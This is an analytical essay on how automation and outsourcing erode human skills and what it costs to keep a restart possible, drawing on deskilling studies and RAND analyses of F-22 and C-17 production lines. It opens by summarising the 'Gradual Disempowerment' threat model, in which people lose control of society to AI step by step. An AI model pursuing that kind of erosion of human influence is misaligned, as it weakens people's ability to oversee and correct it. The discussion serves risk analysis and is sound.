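Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could lose control of their societies to AI in small steps, without any AI system seizing power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work and take part.
2. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply reduces this dependence.
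3. Competition pushes companies and governments to use it, even if few people want the overall result.
4. People then have less influence as workers, consumers and voters, and a loss in one area makes losses in the others more likely.
5. The loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

Most of this is about influence rather than skill, but skill affects the last step. If people have lost the skill to do a job, or never had it, their threat to take it back from a machine is weaker, and they may not notice when the machine does it badly. The American computer makers in Pisano and Shih's account ended up in a similar position with their Asian contractors, because each step in outsourcing had made the next more attractive.

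The evidence for this part of the argument is weaker than the reasoning, because few researchers have studied people who returned to manual work permanently. Most have tested people's manual work for an hour, or on days between uses of the automated tool.

| Evidence | Did people return to working without the tool? | What was measured | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedersen and colleagues | Yes, after the clinics removed it | No significant change in detection | Whether longer or heavier use would cause a loss |
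| Finnish accounting firm | Yes, for its fixed-asset work | No scores, but errors and about two years of relearning | How much skill the accountants had before |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Only on some days | Lower detection without AI | That AI caused it, and that it would last |
| Okumura and colleagues | Only in some rooms | No decline without AI | What would happen if the AI were removed |
| Casner and colleagues | For parts of a simulator session | Weak navigation and diagnosis of faults | That the pilots were once better |
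| Shen and Tamkin | For a quiz | Less learning with AI | The effect on a career |
| METR | Many refused | Unwillingness | Any loss of ability |

The only trial that compared doctors' performance before they used the AI and after it was removed found no significant loss. Most of the doctors had done about a hundred or more examinations with it. The accounting firm had relied on its software for at least seven years and had handed over far more of the task. These cases may lie at two ends of a range, with little evidence in between.

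### Three replies

Some skills are not worth keeping. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, call the change "skill reallocation" and compare it to the use of calculators and autopilot. If AI reliably points out polyps, a doctor can pay less attention to spotting them and more to exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

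An organization can let a skill go more safely when a failure of the tool would be obvious and a substitute is available. Long division is such a skill, because another calculator is usually close at hand and a broken one rarely gives a plausible wrong answer. Casner's pilots are a more worrying case, since they kept the steering skill that the autopilot had replaced but struggled to work out where they were. When a tool can be wrong without anyone noticing, somebody has to be able to judge its work. Shen and Tamkin tested code reading and error finding for this reason, and the participants who used AI did worst at finding errors.

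A second reply is that AI can teach the skills it replaces. Designing the mathematics tutor to give hints removed much of the harm, and other trials found a clear benefit. Fan describes a trial of 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without the assistant, by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain was still there a week later. The gains went mainly to people who had asked the assistant for explanations. People who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

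In another trial, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI system assessed them and gave advice. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures, which is a large effect. Showing empathy in conversation is at least partly tacit, and people learn it by trying and getting a response, so the result suggests that AI can help to pass on more than book knowledge. But these people had come to learn, while an employee with a deadline has more reason to ask for the answer. An employer who bought the tool to save time may also not want to pay for the extra time employees need to learn with it.

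The third reply is that capable AI could make a restart easier, even as its use causes skills to fade. Much of the work in earlier restarts was reading old records and working out what they meant. The accountants reconstructed calculations from a manual, and NASA's engineers turned a dismantled F-1 into a computer model. AI can search an archive, explain unfamiliar documents, write missing software and coach new staff. None of the studies above tested this reply, but it is plausible, especially for work such as programming and accounting, where the records contain most of what a newcomer needs.

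The argument is less convincing for work like making Fogbank. No record mentioned the impurity, so an AI system could at best have suggested it as one of many possible causes, and people would still have had to run the trials. Records may also become scarcer once machines do the work and nobody writes down how to do it by hand.

Whether AI can help also depends on why an organization wants to take the work back from its AI system. If the supplier raises its price or the system performs badly, a rival system may take over, and the organization may never need the human skill. If the organization no longer trusts AI with the work, it will hesitate to let AI train the replacements. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, gave Science Media Centre the example of a cyberattack that suddenly deprives doctors of their AI support. They would need their own skill immediately,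 and an AI tutor might also be unavailable.

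## Ways of keeping a restart possible, and what they cost

Doctors who suddenly lost their AI support would have only the skills they had kept up. A manufacturer would have longer to recover, but it too has to prepare for a restart while its people still know the work. It can save records and tools, keep people in practice, keep producing at a low rate, or delay the need for a restart. The cheaper methods mostly preserve explicit knowledge.

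| Method | What it preserves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, films and interviews | Explicit knowledge, and tacit knowledge that people can explain when asked | Bodily skill, teamwork, anything nobody knew mattered |
| Tools in storage | Equipment and the know-how built into it | The people who used it, and the suppliers |
| Maintenance work | Repair skills and some manufacturing skills | Building a complete new unit |
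| Regular practice of the whole task | Individual skill and coordination | Whatever the practice leaves out |
| Production at a low rate | Nearly all the know-how, including lucky accidents of plant and routine | Suppliers that need larger orders |
| A stockpile or a substitute | The supply of a usable product | The skill of making the original |

### Records and tools saved at closure

Manufacturers used to close production lines as quickly and cheaply as they could. Some had a reason to keep a line closed, since the old product might compete with their next one. Birkler and colleagues instead recommended a "smart shutdown", which assumes that none of the current workers will be there for the restart. With help from aircraft makers, they listed 40 items worth saving and judged 26 essential, including drawings, test procedures, software source code and inspection records. Only three of the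 essential items were expensive to keep: the tools for making and assembling parts, the master gauges, and any machine tools unique to the product.

Purchasing records might deserve the most attention, because a weapons manufacturer may buy 60 to 80 percent of a modern system from other companies. Planners also have to work out which suppliers are likely to survive. This planning should start no later than the last production order, since some suppliers finish their share of the work years before the final unit is complete.

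Birkler and colleagues also recommended filming the work and interviewing key staff. One large aerospace company spent about 18 months doing this, with a team of 50 to 75 people planning for a restart and 25 watching the last unit go down the line and noting every difference between the written plan and what the workers did. The team also asked all the production workers what they would want to pass on.

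Such interviews are a good way to collect what Collins called relational knowledge, which could be written down but hasn't been. Watching the work can also reveal habits that the workers are unaware of, but the observer has to realize that a habit matters. A film of the old Fogbank process would have shown people cleaning the material in the usual way, with no sign of the impurity they were leaving behind. Keeping samples of raw materials and half-finished products would also make sense, because a later chemist can measure things that nobody thought to record.

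Storing tools can save far more money than it costs. After the government cancelled the B-1A bomber, its manufacturer, Rockwell, spent about $10 million of its own money storing the special tools used to build it. By Rockwell's own estimate, those tools saved about $1 billion when the government later ordered the B-1B. Most cancelled aircraft are never revived, however, so storing their tools usually brings no such saving.

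### Using AI to record what experts know

AI systems could make interviews much cheaper, since they can question every worker, ask follow-up questions and compare the answers. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) tested an AI agent that questioned employees to reconstruct missing descriptions of a company's data. The agent recovered about 95 percent of the information, and could do so without reaching the one specialist who had known it all.

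However, the companies and employees were simulated, and everything the agent had to find was already in words. The test therefore shows that an agent can track down scattered information, but not that it can draw out skills people struggle to describe.

Stronger evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies based on what it had learned from past conversations, including what the best agents did differently. With it, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents who had used the assistant kept some of their improvement when it was temporarily out of service, so they had apparently learned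 from it.

This is probably the best evidence that AI can pass on know-how that experts never wrote down. Support agents do their work in text, though, so the conversations recorded nearly everything they did. A welder's work leaves no such record, and cameras and sensors would capture only part of it. The experts were also still working and could deal with anything the assistant got wrong. Neither study tested whether newcomers could run a process with only the AI's record to guide them once the experts had gone, which is the case that matters most for a restart.

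### Keeping people in practice

Repair work can preserve a manufacturer's skills between orders. Birkler and colleagues suggested that the armed forces should consider sending weapons back to their original maker for overhaul if they might want more of them later. They judged that several restarts would have taken more time and money if the maker had not been doing this work. The customer pays for overhauls anyway, so the extra cost may be small. But maintenance helps only if it is similar enough to production, and France's long experience of running reactors did not preserve its skill at building them.

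The law requires airlines to keep their pilots in practice. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Since 2019, airlines have also had to give pilots simulator training in flying by hand at low speed, with unreliable airspeed readings, and during instrument departures and arrivals.

An organization that requires practice should first find out which part of the skill fades, so that it can choose exercises that cover it. The pilots Casner and colleagues tested could still steer well, but they lost track of their position and followed false airspeed readings. Counting landings would not have revealed either problem, while the newer training covers at least the false airspeed readings.

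The Ise shrine in Japan is the best-known example of keeping a skill in practice over centuries. Carpenters first rebuilt it in 690 and now do so every 20 years, on a plot next to the old buildings. They completed the sixty-second rebuilding in 2013, at a cost of roughly 55 billion yen, and are due to finish the next in 2033. The 20-year interval allows a carpenter to help with one rebuilding as an apprentice, take a leading part in the next and advise on a third.

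Even Ise once had to restart, after civil wars interrupted the rebuilding for more than 120 years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Nobody who had worked on the last shrine before the wars could have lived to work on the next one. Carpenters kept building other wooden shrines and temples in the meantime, which must have helped.

Practice preserves a skill beyond one career only if newcomers take part. In a student paper at the US Air War College, *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, Buffett (2013) proposes two conditions for passing on weapons-design skill: close working groups that mix generations, and a records system designed with tacit knowledge in mind. She concludes that Livermore met neither. Her view is harsher than that of Sims and Henke, who thought the laboratories had successfully rebuilt their knowledge around simulation.

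Buffett found more concern about the problem in civil nuclear power. Germany, for example, had decided to close all its reactors, and the number of nuclear science students fell sharply. But its regulators still needed experts to keep the plants safe until the last one closed.

### Keeping the line open

Companies and governments mean different things by keeping a line warm. Birkler and colleagues use the term for a line that has all its tools in place but is staffed only by caretakers, which preserves the equipment but lets the workers' skill fade. Keeping the workers means giving them something to build, and it is expensive to run a factory well below the output it was designed for.

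Reopening the M-1 tank factories after a long closure would cost about $1 billion, by one estimate. Keeping them open at the lowest practical output, about ten tanks a month at $5 million each, would cost as much after 20 months, assuming that nobody wants the tanks. Rough calculations for other systems also gave a break-even point of one to two years. If the gap is likely to last longer, closing the line properly is usually cheaper, but it is unsuitable if the customer could not wait for a restart. Birkler and colleagues thought this might be the case for critical parts for ships' reactors.

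*Ending F-22A Production*, a 2010 RAND study, compares options for the whole programme that built the F-22, an American stealth fighter. The Air Force wanted to know what it would cost to stop production, with or without keeping the ability to restart it. RAND assumed that the Air Force might buy 75 more aircraft.

| Option (2008 dollars) | One-time cost of closing and reopening | Average cost per aircraft | Total cost |
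|---|---|---|---|
| Close for good | $79 million | No more aircraft | $0.4 billion |
| Close, then restart after two years | $513 million | $227 million | $17.0 billion |
| Warm line (five aircraft a year for three years, then more) | $111 million | $213 million | $16.0 billion |
| Continue at 20 aircraft a year | $79 million | $173 million | $13.0 billion |

Most of the $0.4 billion for closing the line is for support work that the Air Force would have to pay for anyway.

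A restart would therefore cost 31 percent more than continuing production, and a warm line would cost 23 percent more. RAND's text gives 40 and 30 percent, but those figures match the totals that include inflation, so they partly reflect the higher prices of buying the aircraft later.

A restart would cost an extra $4 billion, of which only about a tenth is for closing and reopening the line. Nearly all the rest would go to building and supporting the aircraft, which would cost more partly because the workforce would have lost some of what it had learned.

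Preparing for the restart would be cheap by comparison. Closing the line with a restart in mind would cost $104 million, which is $25 million more than closing it for good, almost entirely because of the cost of packing and storing tools. RAND warned that tools left under covers in the factory give only the appearance of a production capability. It therefore added about $65 million to keep 100 key people for two years. The cost would range from $32 million for 50 people to $97 million for 150. They would maintain the information systems, preserve the programme's experience, and do whatever else was needed to keep the programme ready.

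The warm line saves $1 billion over a restart only if the full order follows. If the Air Force never ordered the 75 aircraft, it would have wasted about $90 million on the tools and key staff, whereas with a warm line it would already have bought 15 aircraft at more than twice the usual price.

### Whether the suppliers would still be there

The F-22 had nearly 1,000 direct suppliers. RAND asked the main contractors how a two-year gap would affect the suppliers. The contractors thought that about 20 percent of them had at least a 50 percent chance of a problem that could make them unavailable, and that another 45 percent had a 10 to 50 percent chance. Among makers of the aircraft's electronics, 44 percent had at least a 50 percent chance.

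The contractors expected few suppliers to go out of business. They worried more that suppliers would lose the skilled workers, processes or facilities needed for the job. Lockheed Martin and Boeing expected that nearly half of their suppliers would have to requalify, to prove they could still make the part properly. Requalifying an existing process takes up to six months, but qualifying a new supplier of a complex system might take five years.

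These are the contractors' guesses about other companies. The contractors stood to gain from continued production, and they would not let RAND question the suppliers directly because they feared it would make later negotiations harder. About 63 percent of the suppliers were also working on the newer F-35 fighter, which would keep them in related work but might leave them no capacity for the F-22.

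### What became of the F-22 line

The government ended production at 187 aircraft. Congress had asked for a plan to preserve the tools, and according to RAND, the Air Force could not use that year's aircraft procurement money to dispose of them until 45 days after delivering the plan. The Air Force later stored the main tools in a warehouse at an army depot in California.

In 2016 the Air Force studied what a restart would involve. Rogoway and Trevithick (2018), in *Here’s The F-22 Production Restart Study The USAF Has Kept Secret*, published the study after a freedom of information request. About 95 percent of the tooling was still available, but the factory space had gone or was in use for other aircraft. The Air Force estimated that it would take five years and $9.9 billion to get ready for production:

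- $5.8 billion to redesign four subsystems
- $1.5 billion in additional government costs
- $1.2 billion to requalify suppliers of parts and materials
- $1.2 billion in other restart costs
- $0.2 billion to refurbish the tools

Storing the tools had solved only a small part of the problem. The radar and engine were no longer in production, so the Air Force expected to redesign both, along with the software. The fourth subsystem was a placeholder for anything else that needed replacing. Much of the expense came from obsolete parts, and even keeping the entire workforce would not have avoided it.

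The Air Force expected 194 new F-22s to cost $206 million to $216 million each. The last F-22 had cost $137 million, according to TWZ's *Study On Restarting F-22 Production Has Finally Arrived, Here’s The Verdict*, although inflation explains part of the difference. Heather Wilson, then Secretary of the Air Force, called a restart "very expensive" and said there were no plans for one, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Air Force has no plans to restart the F-22*.

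The estimate may have been too high. Rogoway and Trevithick suspected that the Air Force had decided on its conclusion in advance because it feared that new F-22s would take money from the F-35. The Air Force also did not consider whether F-35 parts or suppliers could reduce the cost. But even at half the price, getting ready would have cost far more than the $330 million RAND had earlier estimated for a restart after two years, with key staff still on the payroll and no redesign of major systems.

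### Stockpiles and substitutes

An organization can put off a restart by making more than it needs while the line is running efficiently. It can store parts instead of complete products. For the B-2 bomber, Birkler and colleagues suggested building extra airframes, testing each one with the same set of engines and electronics, and then storing only the airframes, which take longest to make. For the F-22, RAND suggested that buying parts in advance from the riskiest suppliers could be cheaper than requalifying them later, though Congress would have to give special permission.

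A stockpile lasts only a limited time, and the skill of making the product fades in the meantime. If the stock will last 20 years and a restart takes five, the restart has to begin by year 15, when plenty of stock remains and the expense is hard to justify. Stored goods can also deteriorate or become obsolete.

A substitute may avoid the need for the old process, but developing one takes time. It is best to start while the original is still in production, because engineers can compare the two and fall back on the original if the substitute fails. NNSA dropped the idea of a substitute for Fogbank in 2000, then returned to it during a crisis.

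An organization may also have to preserve skills at other sites while it waits for a process to restart. NNSA spent $24 million keeping the Pantex assembly plant on standby during the Fogbank delay.

### When the option is worth its cost

A simple rule covers most of these choices. It is worth paying to keep a restart possible if

C < p × S

- C is the yearly cost of keeping the option.
- p is the chance, in any one year, of needing the restart.
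- S is how much less the restart would cost because of the preparation, including any losses from delay that it avoids.

Suppose a company has outsourced some work but spends $300,000 a year to keep a few people practiced in it, which would save $10 million if the company had to take the work back. If the chance of having to do so is 5 percent each year, the practice is worth $500,000 a year and the company should pay for it. If the chance is 2 percent, the practice is worth $200,000 a year and the company should let the skill lapse. The break-even chance is 3 percent a year. If the three numbers stay the same from year to year, the interest rate makes no difference.

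Dropping the skill is hard to reverse, so when p is uncertain and likely to become clearer soon, the company also has a reason to keep the skill for another year before deciding.

If the cost comes all at once, the company should weigh it against the chance of ever needing the restart. By Rockwell's figures, storing the B-1A tools was worthwhile if there was more than a 1 percent chance that the bomber would go back into production.

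RAND used this kind of reasoning in a 2012 study of tools for the C-17, a large transport aircraft whose production was about to end. It calculated how likely a restart would have to be to justify keeping each kind of tool, without trying to predict whether production would ever restart. This threshold ranged from 2 percent for large fabrication tools to 88 percent for some large handling equipment. Two groups of small, bulky items were not worth keeping even if a restart was certain, because storing them would cost more than replacing them.

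| Chance of a restart | Tools worth keeping | Value of the tools | Extra cost of keeping them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 6,700 | $258 million | $10 million |
| 25% | About 28,100 | $445 million | $31 million |
| Certain | About 42,800 | $652 million | $135 million |

The first few million dollars preserve the most valuable tools, and further spending preserves less and less. Even with all the tools in storage, reopening the line would cost $2.1 billion to $2.7 billion before it produced an aircraft. Without them, it would cost about $540 million more. If 150 new aircraft were built, having the tools would reduce the price of each by about 1.5 percent.

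The rule works for tools because their replacement cost is known, but it is much harder to apply to people. Keeping 100 key F-22 staff would have cost about $32 million a year. With a 5 percent yearly chance of a restart, keeping them would be worthwhile only if it made the restart about $650 million cheaper. That is possible, since a restart would cost $4 billion more than continuous production, but RAND did not estimate how much of the difference the staff would save. For a process like Fogbank, the saving cannot be known in advance because nobody knows what the preparation would need to preserve.

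Even when keeping a restart possible is worth the money, the people who would pay for it may not benefit. Contractors have little reason to store tools that take up floor space and earn nothing, so Birkler and colleagues wanted the government to pay. Inside a company, a manager who cuts a training budget gets credit for the saving that year, but a successor may have to pay for a restart ten years later. A company can also benefit from storage that someone else pays for. RAND noted that if the Air Force stored C-17 tools, Boeing would gain a slight advantage over its rivals in a future competition. Whoever would have to pay for the restart should therefore decide whether to keep the option, and should fund it separately from the budget of the department handing over the work.

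### Checks before approving a hand-off

An organization can make some inexpensive checks before it hands over work, and repeat them afterwards:

1. List the people who could still do the whole job without the contractor or the machine. A department may have twenty people who can each do a part and only one who can put the parts together.
2. Write down when each of them last did it. Someone who has supervised the work for eight years may have a misleading job title.
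3. Find out who is learning the work, and whether they will be ready before the experienced people retire. If nobody is, the organization has already set a date on which it will lose the skill.
4. Take some of the work back for a short time, and record how long it takes and how many mistakes people make.

The trial should use real work and include newer staff as well as veterans. They should do the work without the tool, the contractor's help or advance notice, unless they could count on these in a real emergency. Someone with an independent understanding of the work has to check the results. The Finnish accountants thought their new system was working, because nobody there could recognize the error.

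The organization should run the first trial before the hand-off and repeat it about once a year, keeping the task as similar as possible. A single trial soon after the hand-off is not enough, because it mostly measures skill gained earlier. If a team of five spends one week a year on this, it takes about 2 percent of their working time. Managers can also use the results to estimate S, the number most often missing from the rule.

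Managers should decide in advance what trial result would make them act. For example, they might agree to bring back a tenth of the work if a trial ever takes twice as long as the first one. Otherwise they may accept each small decline, as they accepted each small hand-off.
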